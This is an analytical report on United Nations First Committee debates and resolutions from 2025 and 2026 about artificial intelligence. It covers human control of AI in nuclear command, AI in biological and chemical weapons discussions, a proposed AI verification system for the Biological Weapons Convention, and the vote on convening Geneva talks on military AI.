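France explained the three Western nuclear powers' votes in a joint statement, *Explanation of vote* (2025), which covers nine texts and has three sentences on this one. The three countries could not support the resolution because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also repeated their commitment to human control. Japan abstained for a similar reason, wanting a better balance between risks and opportunities. India said that AI could improve nuclear command.

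The complaint depends on a claim about the text and on the claim that AI could make nuclear command safer. ORF argues the second claim more fully than any of the governments did, saying that better information processing could reduce human bias and false alarms and so help prevent an accidental launch. This is plausible, since a model that recognised sunlight on clouds would have been valuable in 1983. But there are no real attacks to learn from, so it is hard to show in advance that a model would be safer, and the governments offered no evidence of this in their explanations of vote.

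The claim is that a fair resolution would have given these benefits more space. As a sponsor, Mexico could not respond in an explanation of vote, but it had addressed the general point earlier in the session. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* quotes Mexico as saying that states must "avoid a narrative of the benefits" of military AI. Mexico argued that talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarisation, when the aim should be to prevent conflict.

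That answer is not entirely satisfactory, because using software to prevent false alarms helps keep the peace, whatever one's view of the military. The better answer is that the operative paragraphs would not stop a state from using AI to filter out false alarms, as long as people controlled and oversaw the system. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more on benefits, and both voted in favour. Australia welcomed the paragraph on opportunities, and Switzerland said that Mexico had improved the balance during the talks.

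France, the United Kingdom and the United States also voted against paragraph 4, which put the subject on the Assembly's next agenda. Japan shared their complaint about balance but supported the paragraph, which would have let states discuss the benefits at length. These votes suggest that balance was not the three powers' main concern. They probably did not want the Assembly to debate their nuclear command regularly. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave a more general reason for opposing the other military AI text, which it feared would lead to "a global governance regime" for AI.

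### Russia's and India's case for waiting

Russia urged other states to vote no and gave the longest explanation of any opponent, in a speech that UN Transcripts recorded the day before the vote. It first argued that AI in nuclear command should not be separated from strategic stability, the balance that discourages each side from attacking first. That balance also depends on missile defences, conventional weapons and many other factors.

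These issues are connected, but governments have reduced individual nuclear risks before without resolving the others. In 1971, in the middle of the Cold War and with no shared plan for disarmament, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A commitment on AI would be an obvious addition to that agreement.

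Russia also argued that the discussion should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons because the subject is extremely sensitive. The sponsors answer this with the reference to paragraph 58, under which all states should consider ways of preventing nuclear war. The populations of states without nuclear weapons would also suffer in such a war. Russia is right that only the nuclear-armed states know how their systems work and can change them, and Australia agreed that any future talks need to include them. But the resolution does not ask them to reveal secrets or prevent them from holding their own talks.

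Russia's strongest argument was that states have no agreed meaning for "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. India made a similar point when it abstained, calling the subject "very complex" and in need of more discussion. The sponsors' reply is paragraph 3, which calls for common understandings of those terms. Mexico also told the Committee that its consultations had shown that constructive dialogue was possible.

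The Assembly still awkwardly demands human control in paragraph 1 before asking states to work out what it means in paragraph 3. A government that takes its promises seriously might reasonably want to settle the meaning first, but that is a reason to abstain, as India did, and continue the discussion. Russia voted against the agenda item that would have allowed for that discussion.

India also objected that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. The resolution gives little ground for this objection, because its warnings concern AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and it encourages other uses. ORF's account suggests a more practical motive for India's caution. The think tank sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, but wants it to upgrade the system to keep up with China and Pakistan. It argues that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity".

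### The reasons of the other nuclear-armed states

According to RSIS, China's reasoning was similar to that of the Western nuclear powers. China may also have disliked the request for published policies. When it explained its vote on a Japanese disarmament text the same week, it argued that transparency should be voluntary and should reflect the differences between states' nuclear forces. China has a smaller arsenal than Russia or the United States and has traditionally relied on secrecy to protect it. Reporting on NC3 under paragraph 2 is voluntary, but China may have expected others to treat it as a standard.

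RSIS reports that Pakistan thought the resolution was too narrow, because it left out nuclear risks from AI outside NC3, and that it ignored differences in how states run their systems and what they disclose. The first point is a good one, since a rule about NC3 would not address the threat to hidden missiles that Pakistan had described to the Secretary-General that spring. The sponsors could reply that a two-page text on one risk is easier to agree on than a text on all of them, though Pakistan did not vote for this one.

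North Korea did not explain its vote on this text. In a speech on other drafts, it rejected any discussion of its nuclear status in the Committee's resolutions. Publishing a policy on nuclear command would not require North Korea to give up its weapons, so its vote probably reflected a general refusal to accept outside demands. Israel commented on several nuclear texts but not on this one.

### Whether national pledges are enough

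France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated their own commitment immediately after rejecting the text, though they did not argue outright that it made the resolution unnecessary. India likewise told the Committee that humans would make its decisions to use nuclear weapons. An opponent could fairly ask what a resolution adds if governments already promise what it demands.

Russia, Israel and North Korea had made no comparable public promise about AI and nuclear weapons by the time of the vote. The existing promises differ in scope. The one made by France, the United Kingdom and the United States probably covers missile warning, while those made by India and by the American and Chinese presidents refer only to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

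A promise to keep humans in control of a launch is also easy to withdraw and hard to check. In the same speech, India itself raised these objections to national moratoria on producing nuclear material for weapons. It dismissed them as "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", and preferred a treaty.

However, resolution 80/23 does not solve this problem, because it asks for more national promises. These would improve only modestly on the existing ones, by being public, having similar wording and coming with a request that governments explain how they carry them out. For France, the United Kingdom and the United States, only the request for an explanation would be a real addition. They could have voted for the text without changing their stated policy.

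### How much of nuclear command the text covers

NC3 covers far more than the decision to launch, including radios, satellites, maintenance records and cables, and much of it already works automatically. No opponent developed this point into an objection, but Switzerland came close when it explained its vote in favour. It said the text did not consider what is specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons, and did not set out the next steps in enough detail.

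In paragraph 1, the Assembly asked for human control and oversight of the "systems", not for a person to approve each action inside them. This wording can be read to mean that a commander who can inspect, override and switch off the software satisfies the paragraph. A stricter reading that required approval of each action would be unworkable. If a storm cuts one communications link, software has to move a message to another without waiting for an officer's permission, and a delay could be dangerous.

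There is also a strong argument for the broad scope. A resolution limited to the launch decision would have been clearer and might have won more votes, but it would not have covered false warnings that reach a leader before that decision. A better approach would divide NC3 by function. A person would have to decide on and order any launch, people would have to check warnings against independent sensors, and routine communications would need only general supervision. The "common understandings" in paragraph 3 could take that form.

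Switzerland raised a related problem with the paragraph listing technical risks, on which it abstained. It said the paragraph mixes risks specific to AI with risks such as malfunction and intrusion, which threaten any digital system. It also thought the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The first criticism is correct, but the second is less convincing because the Assembly wrote that errors could produce misleading "understandings", which "in turn" could lead to the use of a weapon. That wording leaves room for a person to be misled by the error or to notice it. South Korea was the only state to vote against this paragraph without also opposing the whole text.

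### The link to disarmament

Mexico told the Committee that states should read the measures in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times in the resolution, including in each of the first three operative paragraphs. A nuclear-armed government might therefore suspect that a vote for human control would later count as a vote for giving up its arsenal.

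None of the opponents raised this when explaining their votes, and it would have been a weak objection. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five recognised nuclear powers, agreed in 2010 that total elimination is the only absolute guarantee against nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States began their joint statement by calling a world without these weapons their ultimate goal. The resolution sets no date for that goal and does not mention the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. References to that treaty were one of their main complaints about other drafts.

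The phrase mattered more to the resolution's supporters. Zimbabwe said that it cast its vote "not as a license for any use or threat of use", and repeated that reducing risk cannot replace disarmament. Iran voted in favour on similar grounds. Without the phrase, some of these states might have seen the text as advice on how to run a nuclear arsenal responsibly, and refused to support it. Mexico would therefore have risked losing votes by removing the phrase, with little sign that it would gain a nuclear-armed state's vote in return.

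### What the resolution can achieve

RSIS calls the resolution a significant step towards international rules. In its view, the Assembly has created expectations about responsible conduct and an inclusive forum where states can gradually develop norms. It also thinks four of the five recognised nuclear powers opposed the resolution to avoid such expectations, which it takes as a sign that even non-binding texts can create them.

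The word "platform" overstates what the resolution creates. Mexico had assured the Committee that the draft proposed no new process, and the only fixed result is an item on the 2026 agenda. Opposition from nuclear-armed states is also uncertain evidence that the resolution will have an effect. These states have voted for decades against texts calling for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, and those texts have not changed their doctrines. Still, five of them voted to take this subject off the agenda, which suggests that they expected further discussion to be at least inconvenient.

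ORF is more cautious. It considers the resolution a constructive way around the impasse over disarmament, but thinks that rivalry gives nuclear-armed states strong reasons to adopt AI and keep quiet about it. It also suggests that the votes show how states with nuclear-armed neighbours see the danger. The record doesn't support this very well, and alliance membership predicts the votes much better than geography does. Kazakhstan, which borders Russia and China, sponsored the text, while Japan, South Korea, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine abstained.

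ORF's best point is that AI may shorten decisions so much that leaders misjudge each other in a crisis. It argues that this is now the main danger, rather than whether a human is involved. The Assembly mentions shorter response times in the preamble but doesn't address them in any operative paragraph. It could have asked states to plan for a minimum time between a warning and any decision, or to avoid policies that require a launch before the first missile lands. States would have found these requests harder to accept than a promise of human control, but they would have addressed the problem more directly.

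The resolution had one early effect that neither institute mentions. India had not referred to nuclear weapons in its spring reply to the Secretary-General, but the vote led it to state that humans would decide on their use. The new American administration likewise endorsed the 2022 commitment, in the broad form that covers "informing" a decision. Both governments declined to support the resolution, but other states can now quote these statements back to them.

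Russia, Israel and North Korea are harder cases, and a published policy from any of them would be better evidence of success than a few more votes in favour. Even then, outsiders could not inspect the software. RSIS is right that the main difficulty is deciding what counts as control and oversight, and holding governments to account for systems they keep secret. The agenda item gave Mexico another chance in autumn 2026 to work on defining control and oversight, and to win over the allies that had abstained.

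## AI in the First Committee's debates on biological and chemical weapons

The First Committee debated "other weapons of mass destruction" on 22 and 23 October 2025, just over a week before it voted on Mexico's nuclear resolution. This annual debate covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, but few delegates use it to warn that AI could help someone make them. Two of the 16 speakers on 23 October mentioned AI, according to a transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting*, 2025). On the second morning of the 2023 debate, two of the first 26 speakers had mentioned it. The lists of speakers differ too much to measure a trend, but there is no sign that interest jumped in the years after ChatGPT came out.

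### The debates of 2022 and 2023

Delegates were already worried about terrorists and biological and chemical weapons before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022, about six weeks before the release, the Committee heard that rogue states and non-state actors without nuclear weapons now saw biological and chemical weapons as the best substitute, according to the United Nations press summary *'Poor Man's Atomic Bomb' Made of Dual-Use Biological, Chemical Material* (2022). Anyone who raised AI after the release was adding another method to that existing concern.

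In October 2023 Jamaica spoke on behalf of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a group of mostly small island states. It said that science and technology were increasing the possibilities for acquiring and using biological weapons, including for non-state actors. Mexico warned the same day that synthetic biology and related fields could create risks "with catastrophic global impact". The summary of both speeches in the United Nations' *Existence of Nuclear Weapons Creates Temptation, Risk of Use* does not mention AI.

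The United Nations' *First Committee, 15th meeting* (2023) records that Austria and Pakistan mentioned AI the next morning. Austria said that advances in areas such as AI "add to the complexity of the challenges" from the life sciences, and argued that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) therefore urgently needed a mechanism for reviewing new science.

Pakistan described the danger more strongly. It said that biology and chemistry, "intertwined with artificial intelligence", were creating unprecedented risks, and that misuse threatened the norms under both the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. But while Austria asked for a new body to study the problem, Pakistan wanted any controls to be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and warned against "raising new barriers for cooperation".

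The United Kingdom and the United States had more reason than most to mention AI that morning. The Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order, both of which addressed the biological danger, were no more than two weeks away. Yet the British delegate spoke only of "rapid advances in science and technology" that might help people misuse biology. The American delegate mentioned the planned review of scientific developments, then ran out of time and left the rest of his statement to be posted online. Both governments clearly knew about the danger, but they seem to have considered it a matter for other meetings.

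### What the OPCW said in 2024

Chemical weapons already in use took up most of the 2024 debate. Britain, Canada, Germany, New Zealand and the United States all accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine, and several speakers said that Syria was still hiding part of its old programme. In the United Nations' *United Kingdom Will Hold All Chemical Weapons Users to Account*, which summarises the first day, AI does not come up at all. Germany had held a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in Berlin four months earlier, but the summary of its speech is entirely about Russia. (Such summaries are selective, so Germany may have said more.)

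According to the United Nations' *Military Application of Emerging Technologies Outpacing Norms Against Misuse*, Hong Li, the OPCW's director of external relations, said on the second day that AI, 3D printing, advances in biochemistry and the risks from non-state actors were all within the organisation's purview. He presented this as part of the OPCW's preventive work and made no requests of the Committee.

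Li gave the clearest statement of the danger outside the official meetings, at the disarmament agencies' side event on 25 October 2024. GovConExec's *Disarmament Organizations List Benefits, Concerns Over Access to AI, Other Emerging Technologies* reports that he explained how large language models could enable malicious people to create chemical weapons on their own. According to C4ISRNET, the OPCW had set up a temporary working group that would spend two years from 2025 assessing how AI affects chemical weapons. In the formal debate, Li had only a few minutes and also had to cover Syria and Ukraine.

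### The debate of October 2025

Nepal gave the plainest warning of 2025. After describing what would happen if terrorists obtained nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, it said it was "equally concerned" about the misuse of AI and dual-use technology in connection with such weapons. It did not explain how they might be misused.

China discussed AI in connection with chemical weapons. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, supported "actively addressing the challenges" of technologies such as AI and better governance of chemical security. He mentioned a workshop that China had run with the OPCW in Shanghai, the organisation's first on building AI skills, and offered developing countries more help of this kind. In a longer passage on biology, he warned that people might misuse biotechnology but did not mention AI.

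South Korea was the only speaker on 23 October to describe AI as helpful, referring to an American plan to use AI in support of the BWC. Austria, Norway and the United Kingdom had told the Secretary-General that spring that AI could help verify arms control agreements, but none of them repeated this in the debate. Austria's omission is the most striking, because its written reply had also warned that chatbots could help people make weapons, and in 2023 it had cited AI as a reason for a scientific mechanism under the BWC. In October it called for that mechanism and for progress on verification, but did not give AI as a reason.

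The OPCW's speaker did not mention AI either, although the organisation's working group had started work that year. He talked about Syria, Ukraine and the four states that have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

The table gives examples from the three debates rather than a full count, because many delegations shorten their speeches to fit the time limit and post the complete text online.

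| What the speaker connected with these weapons | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI as a danger or challenge | Austria and Pakistan (2023), OPCW (2024), China and Nepal (2025) |
| AI as an aid to verification | South Korea (2025) |
| New science or technology, without naming AI | Bangladesh, CARICOM, Mexico, South Korea and the United Kingdom (2023), Algeria, India, Norway and Timor-Leste (2025) |

The speakers in the first row spoke of complexity, risk, challenge or misuse, but none told the Committee that AI could lower the barrier to making a weapon. The speakers who did describe a lower barrier attributed it to technology in general. CARICOM did so in 2023, and Norway said in 2025 that the tools for engineering pathogens were becoming "more powerful, accessible and harder to regulate". Outside the debate, governments often argued in their written replies that AI in particular makes these weapons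 easier to acquire, and Li made the same argument at the side event.

### What delegates mean by new technology

Delegates in these debates often use the phrase "scientific and technological developments" in support of older demands, so it is not always an implicit reference to AI.

The Secretary-General can investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use through a procedure called the Secretary-General's Mechanism. In 2023 Russia, speaking for 14 states, cited recent scientific developments as a reason to review the Mechanism's guidelines. Germany called this a "thinly veiled" attempt to weaken the Mechanism and perhaps subject it to a Security Council veto. The United States and Norway saw no need for a review. China made a milder version of the Russian argument in 2025. Western delegates who stressed how fast science was changing could therefore strengthen Russia's case for a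 review.

Developing countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Cuba linked new technology to their right under the biological and chemical weapons conventions to obtain equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. In 2025, Algeria complained about the "misuse of emerging technologies" and, a few sentences later, claimed a right to biological technology for its economy and public health. These positions are compatible, but they show why a government might support a sentence about new threats only if the text also includes one about access.

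### Errors in the records

The Committee's official word-for-word records appear months after a meeting, so the main source for recent debates is a set of machine-made transcripts, which contain some mistakes. In the transcript for 23 October 2025, the Philippines mentions a centre in Manila that deals with "Siberian risks in Southeast Asia", but the speaker must have said "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Iran appears to date Israeli attacks on its laboratories to June 2024, a year too early.

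Two of the passages on AI are worded oddly enough to need checking. Nepal's sentence makes sense, but its phrase "integration of AI and dual use technology in the WMDs" should be compared with the written statement before anyone quotes it as policy. South Korea's sentence is more doubtful. In the transcript, its delegate says that the American plan illustrates the opportunities of AI "in the military domain", but checking compliance with a ban on biological weapons is hardly a military use of AI. South Korea had co-written the resolution on AI in the military domain, so the delegate may have used a familiar phrase out of habit.

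Summaries written by humans also contain errors. The 2024 summary describes France as vice-chair of a working group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but France had told the Committee in 2023 that it was vice-chair of the working group on the Biological Weapons Convention. The writer apparently confused the two treaties. The error would mislead anyone trying to work out which treaty was about to get a scientific mechanism.

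### The yearly resolutions

Each autumn the Committee adopts one resolution on the BWC, one on the CWC and one on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. AI does not seem to feature significantly in any of them. Sponsors normally point out a prominent new subject when they present a draft, and neither Hungary in 2023 nor India in 2023 and 2025 mentioned AI. The texts may still refer to it in passing.

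Hungary writes the resolution on the Biological Weapons Convention and insists on being its only sponsor. In 2023 it told the Committee that the draft reflected the outcome of the treaty's 2022 review conference, which had created a working group to strengthen the convention. Hungary had also added a paragraph on the Article VI procedure that allows a party to take a suspected violation to the Security Council, as Russia did in October 2022 when it accused the United States and Ukraine. The changes that year were therefore about diplomacy under the treaty. Technology came in only through the working group, which had the task of designing a scientific mechanism.

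Hungary also said that the Committee had adopted its text by consensus every year, and that another consensus would encourage the working group. Hungary therefore has a strong reason to avoid new subjects. If a state objected to a sentence on AI, for example because it feared new export controls, Hungary would have to drop the sentence or give up the consensus.

Poland drafts the CWC resolution, which is mostly about people who have used chemical weapons and how to hold them responsible. In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly condemned such use "in the strongest possible terms", according to the United Nations' *First Committee Forwards Three Draft Resolutions on Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Two years later, Syria's new government asked for a version that recognised its cooperation and the suffering of the victims. Because the resolution deals with recent attacks and known perpetrators, a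 warning about weapons that AI might one day help someone make would fit awkwardly in it.

India's resolution on terrorists is a much better fit. India has tabled it since 2002, and about 90 states sponsored it in 2024. Reaching Critical Will records that the Committee and the Plenary both adopted the 2025 version without a vote. The resolution is about non-state actors, so it would apply to a terrorist with a commercial chatbot, while the resolutions on military AI would not. It already urges governments to strengthen national measures, so asking them to consider how AI could help terrorists, and what they expect of developers, would be a small addition.

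India itself is the most likely obstacle. It also leaves AI out of its resolution on science and technology, and has warned that regulation might stigmatise the technology. In October 2025 it asked governments to watch transfers of sensitive technology to buyers with links to terrorism. This makes sense for laboratory equipment, which has a seller and a buyer, but does little about an AI model that anyone can download.

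### President Trump's proposal for the Biological Weapons Convention

The boldest idea about AI and these weapons came from outside the First Committee, in President Trump's speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He accused many countries of continuing dangerous research on biological weapons and man-made pathogens, and announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part, but did not say what the system would examine, who would run it, or what would happen if it found something suspicious.

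The announcement was surprising because the United States had done more than any other country to keep verification out of the treaty. Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol with declarations and inspections. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose company and American biodefence secrets. Russia and Iran still bring up the rejection nearly every year. An AI system that worked from data, without foreign inspectors in American laboratories, would avoid part of the objection, which may explain why the idea appealed to the United States.

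A month later, Trump's initiative received a polite but limited response in the First Committee. South Korea took note of it. The United Kingdom (2025) welcomed Trump's remarks on the treaty and agreed that the time was ripe for "an international effort to enforce" it. The quoted words come from the sentence in which Trump announced the AI system, but the British delegate left out the part about AI. Britain was probably glad of any American interest in enforcement but did not want to endorse a system that nobody had described.

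Other governments that discussed verification did not mention the proposal. Austria wanted a new working group on verification and compliance, open to all parties. Thailand and Timor-Leste supported the talks under way in Geneva, and Nepal regretted that the treaty still had no verification mechanism. Iran again accused the United States of blocking a protocol "for decades". Shen called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and welcomed "concrete proposals from all sides", but the United States did not provide details of its proposal.

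There is a reasonable case for the idea. Parties to the BWC have agreed to exchange yearly reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Many submit none, the others write in several languages, and the treaty has only a handful of staff to process the reports. Software could translate them, compare them with scientific publications, trade records and earlier reports, and flag discrepancies. This would cost little and could begin with public information, before governments agreed on anything else.

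That would still be far from verification, which requires collecting reliable information, looking for signs of a violation, investigating them on the spot and deciding what they mean. AI could help a great deal with looking for signs, but that would not make up for the fact that the BWC gives nobody the right to demand the information or visit a laboratory.

On-site visits matter because the Biological Weapons Convention allows a laboratory to grow a dangerous pathogen for a vaccine but not for a weapon, and the equipment and published papers may look similar in both cases. If an AI system examined 10,000 innocent laboratories and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, it would cast suspicion on 100 of them, and the present treaty provides no inspectors who could show that the suspicion was mistaken. Governments could use these false flags to make politically motivated accusations.

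The other problem is trust. Russia accuses the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine, and Western governments call this disinformation. Neither side would accept a verdict from software the other had built. Publishing the model and its data would let everyone test it, but a government with a secret programme could use those tests to learn how to avoid detection. If the designers kept the model secret, other states would have to rely on whoever ran it. The OPCW deals with a similar problem by employing inspectors from many countries and sending samples to several independent laboratories. An AI system for detecting biological weapons programmes would need a similar institution to be trustworthy.

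The American position on AI makes such an institution harder to imagine. *Tech Won't Save Us* (Acheson 2025) reports that, a week after the First Committee's debate on biological weapons, the United States told the committee it rejected all attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance over AI". This position does not directly contradict using AI to check a treaty, which is different from regulating AI. But other governments could hardly trust the system without a say in its design, its data and how its errors are handled, and they would need an international body to exercise that say.

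### Why nuclear command received more attention

By the end of 2025 the General Assembly had adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command but no comparable text on AI and biological or chemical weapons. The First Committee's debates show a similar imbalance. *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror"* (Acheson, 2025) reports that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command that October. Its account of the other weapons of mass destruction focuses on states accusing one another of making or using them.

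The difference had been much smaller in governments' written replies to the Secretary-General that spring, when almost as many states connected AI with biological weapons as supported human control over nuclear weapons. A lack of concern among governments therefore does not explain the larger difference in the First Committee.

The difficulty of explaining the biological danger in a speech of a few minutes probably did more than a lack of expertise to keep delegations from discussing it. By contrast, a machine launching missiles is easy to picture and can be condemned in one sentence. Nepal did tell the Committee that the least developed countries are short of the technical means to enforce disarmament treaties, but small delegations still discussed nuclear command, which is at least as technical and far more secret. Mozambique described how decision-support software can shorten the time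 for human judgement, and Cameroon said that no algorithm should ever decide the fate of humanity. Some of the governments that know most about AI and biology, including the British, said almost nothing about the subject.

Delegates who believe that Russia is regularly violating the Chemical Weapons Convention will naturally use their limited speaking time on that before they turn to AI. In October 2024, Ukraine reported 4,228 cases of Russian forces using chemical weapons and riot control agents. A year later Lithuania, speaking for 49 countries, put the figure at almost 11,000. It also cited three OPCW reports that had confirmed a riot control agent in samples from the front, and it ran out of time before finishing its statement. Russia denies the accusations and makes its own.

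The existence of treaty bodies explains fairly well why the First Committee has been silent on AI and chemical weapons. The OPCW has scientific advisers, training courses and a working group on AI, so a government with a concern can raise it with specialists in The Hague. No such body deals with nuclear command, so Mexico had good reason to bring that subject to the General Assembly.

The BWC has no scientific body, and Kazakhstan complained in 2023 that it was the only major treaty of its kind without an organisation to carry it out. If delegates used the First Committee to fill such gaps, they would discuss AI more in relation to biology than to chemistry. China did the opposite in 2025, mentioning AI only in relation to chemical weapons, where the OPCW already had a programme to report on. Governments may find it easier to mention a subject when an institution has given them something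 to say about it.

The long dispute over verification has probably made this worse, though deadlock alone cannot explain it. Nuclear disarmament was also deadlocked, and frustration with that helped to produce new resolutions. The talks on biological weapons were more hopeful, which may have made delegates more careful. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 review conference, told the Committee that the conference had broken a deadlock of over 20 years. The working group it created was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and Norway said in October 2025 that almost all parties agreed on the group's proposals. Supporters of those proposals had little to gain from a separate text in New York that might reopen the argument.

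The Committee's timetable also separates AI from biological and chemical weapons. On 27 October 2025, four days after the debate on those weapons, it discussed "other disarmament measures", and several delegations made their remarks on AI then. According to the transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025), France called for responsible military AI under human control. France did not repeat the suggestion from its written reply that AI could help to detect tests of chemical and biological weapons. Bangladesh listed both AI and biotechnology among the technologies changing global security, but did not connect them. The Dominican Republic described its agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia to set up a centre for AI training and research. A small mission that had prepared only one statement on AI would probably have delivered it that day.

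First Committee delegates discuss terrorists and weapons of mass destruction every year, and they adopt India's resolution on the subject without a vote. AI's role in biological and chemical weapons is harder for them to address because the danger comes from civilian products, and the difficulty is partly political. A demand about nuclear command applies to nine governments, and most of the states that voted for Mexico's text gave up nothing. A demand about AI and biology would affect companies in a few countries and could lead to limits on who may use their most capable models. Many developing countries have objected for decades to similar limits on laboratory equipment. Pakistan's remark in 2023 about new barriers suggests that they would examine any text on AI and biological weapons for its effect on their own scientists.

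## The Geneva exchanges of June 2026 and the First Committee votes of autumn 2026

Two weeks after its 2025 debate on biological and chemical weapons, the First Committee voted on a second draft resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea about AI in the military domain. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/58. Its main addition to the 2024 text was a provision for three days of talks in Geneva, the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole that was open to every state.

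### The mandate

In operative paragraph 9, which UNODA quotes on its page for the meeting, the Assembly convened "informal exchanges" on the conclusions of the Secretary-General's 2025 report. States were to discuss opportunities and challenges, proposals for new rules, and next steps. UNODA would then write a "factual summary" for the First Committee's 2026 session. Such a summary reports what participants said, not negotiated conclusions, so no government has to agree with it.

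Paragraph 10 opened the meeting to observer states, international and regional organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and companies. In an earlier statement to the Committee, *UNGA 1C80*, the Dutch delegate had said that the Secretary-General's report benefited from such a wide range of contributors and that the talks should continue in the same spirit.

The Secretary-General's conclusions covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the two paragraphs did not limit the talks to conventional weapons. A delegate who wanted to discuss nerve agents could therefore have cited the mandate.

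Before the vote, the Secretariat estimated that the meeting would cost $65,700 for interpretation and documents, $9,500 for two officials to travel to Geneva and $2,400 for a sound technician, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

### The vote and the American reversal

The Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association. The chair announces 163 votes in favour in the machine-made transcript, so either the software misheard or the Secretariat later corrected the count. The Plenary vote was 167–5–5. The United Nations names the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

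A year earlier, only North Korea and Russia had voted against, and the United States had been a sponsor. The resolution lost almost no support when the United States reversed its position. Neither Japan nor any of the United States' NATO allies opposed the text or abstained, although all of them had opposed Mexico's nuclear text or abstained on it.

Explaining the vote afterwards, the American delegate said the Trump administration would reject every UN effort "to assert control over AI", because deciding the technology's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate said the resolution risked becoming the first step towards a global regime with power over American forces, and rejected any reference to human rights law. The delegate also called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI, saying it was the first country whose armed forces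 had published a policy on autonomous weapons and adopted ethical principles for AI. The United States would still talk to other countries about military AI, but outside the UN.

Most of these objections applied equally to the 2024 resolution, which the United States endorsed. That resolution also affirmed that human rights law applied to military AI. The change of administration in January 2025 explains the reversal much better than any change in the wording. The Arms Control Association connects the vote with President Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI, and with the technology industry's claim that even mild international controls would hold companies back.

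The Geneva talks were new, however, and the American objection has more force against them. The three-day meeting could not make decisions, so it did not threaten any state's sovereignty, but the delegate worried mainly about where it might lead. The Assembly has turned talks into a treaty over American opposition before, with the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons. That treaty binds only the states that joined it, which is a good answer to the complaint about sovereignty. That answer is weaker for a government that does not want the UN to set a standard by which others could judge it.

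The sponsors never replied directly to the United States, because they spoke before it did and the rules barred them from explaining their votes. The Dutch delegate had described a "gradual step by step approach" and said, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint". States would define the end point together as their understanding grew. South Korea also presented the exchanges as one step in that process. These statements should have reassured anyone who suspected the sponsors of having a treaty ready, but they could not satisfy the United States, which objected to UN members defining an end point at all.

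### What the paragraph votes show

The Committee also voted on 14 single paragraphs. These were among the results:

| Paragraph | Subject | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preambular 2 | International law, including human rights law | 145–1–11 |
| Preambular 3 | Meaning of "responsible" use | 148–2–7 |
| Preambular 15 | Summits and other meetings outside the UN | 146–0–10 |
| Operative 1 | International law, including human rights law | 144–1–12 |
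| Operative 9 | The Geneva exchanges and the summary | 148–3–6 |
| Operative 10 | Length of the exchanges and who could attend | 143–4–7 |

The tallies do not show how each state voted, but several delegations had announced their votes in advance. Russia and Iran said they would oppose preambular paragraph 3, and only two states did. If they voted as announced, the United States did not vote against that paragraph's use of the word "responsible", which it had promoted since 2023. Russia planned to abstain on the two legal paragraphs, and the American delegate singled out only those two, so the single vote against each was probably American.

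Five states voted against the resolution as a whole, but only three voted against holding the exchanges. The paragraph on who could attend received slightly less support. Russia had complained about the role given to academics, companies and campaigners, and some other states may have agreed.

### Objections from both sides

Russia argued that the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" and exaggerated the risks of AI, which it said could reduce errors in weapons systems. It thought the Geneva meeting had "questionable added value" because the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion under its existing item on new technologies, at no extra cost. This would have saved less than $80,000. The Commission is a body for governments, so moving the talks there would also have removed most of the outside participants Russia objected to.

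Russia also complained that nobody had settled how the discussion would be structured or who would approve the final report. It feared a repeat of the New York consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, where, it said, a limited number of states had restated familiar positions. Ninety-six states, about half the UN's membership, attended those consultations, so "limited" somewhat understates the turnout, though the complaint about familiar positions is more plausible.

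Iran considered it premature to declare that international law fully applies to AI, and wanted a comprehensive study first. It also insisted that a few countries must not monopolise the technology.

Belarus made the objection that matters most for weapons of mass destruction, which was that the draft did not distinguish between fields of disarmament, such as conventional and chemical weapons. This criticism is reasonable, because software that picks targets needs quite different rules from software that designs toxic molecules. But Belarus wanted to leave the subject to the Disarmament Commission and the expert group on autonomous weapons, neither of which has special expertise in chemistry.

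Two supporters thought the text was too weak. Mexico voted in favour but abstained on some paragraphs because states had never agreed on what "responsible" use means. It said that countries already using military AI and those not using it were in unequal positions, and regretted the resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt, a member of the core group that worked on the draft, said that human control could not be "referenced in a thinned out manner" when lives were at stake. It also wanted more weight given to the risks of AI than to its opportunities.

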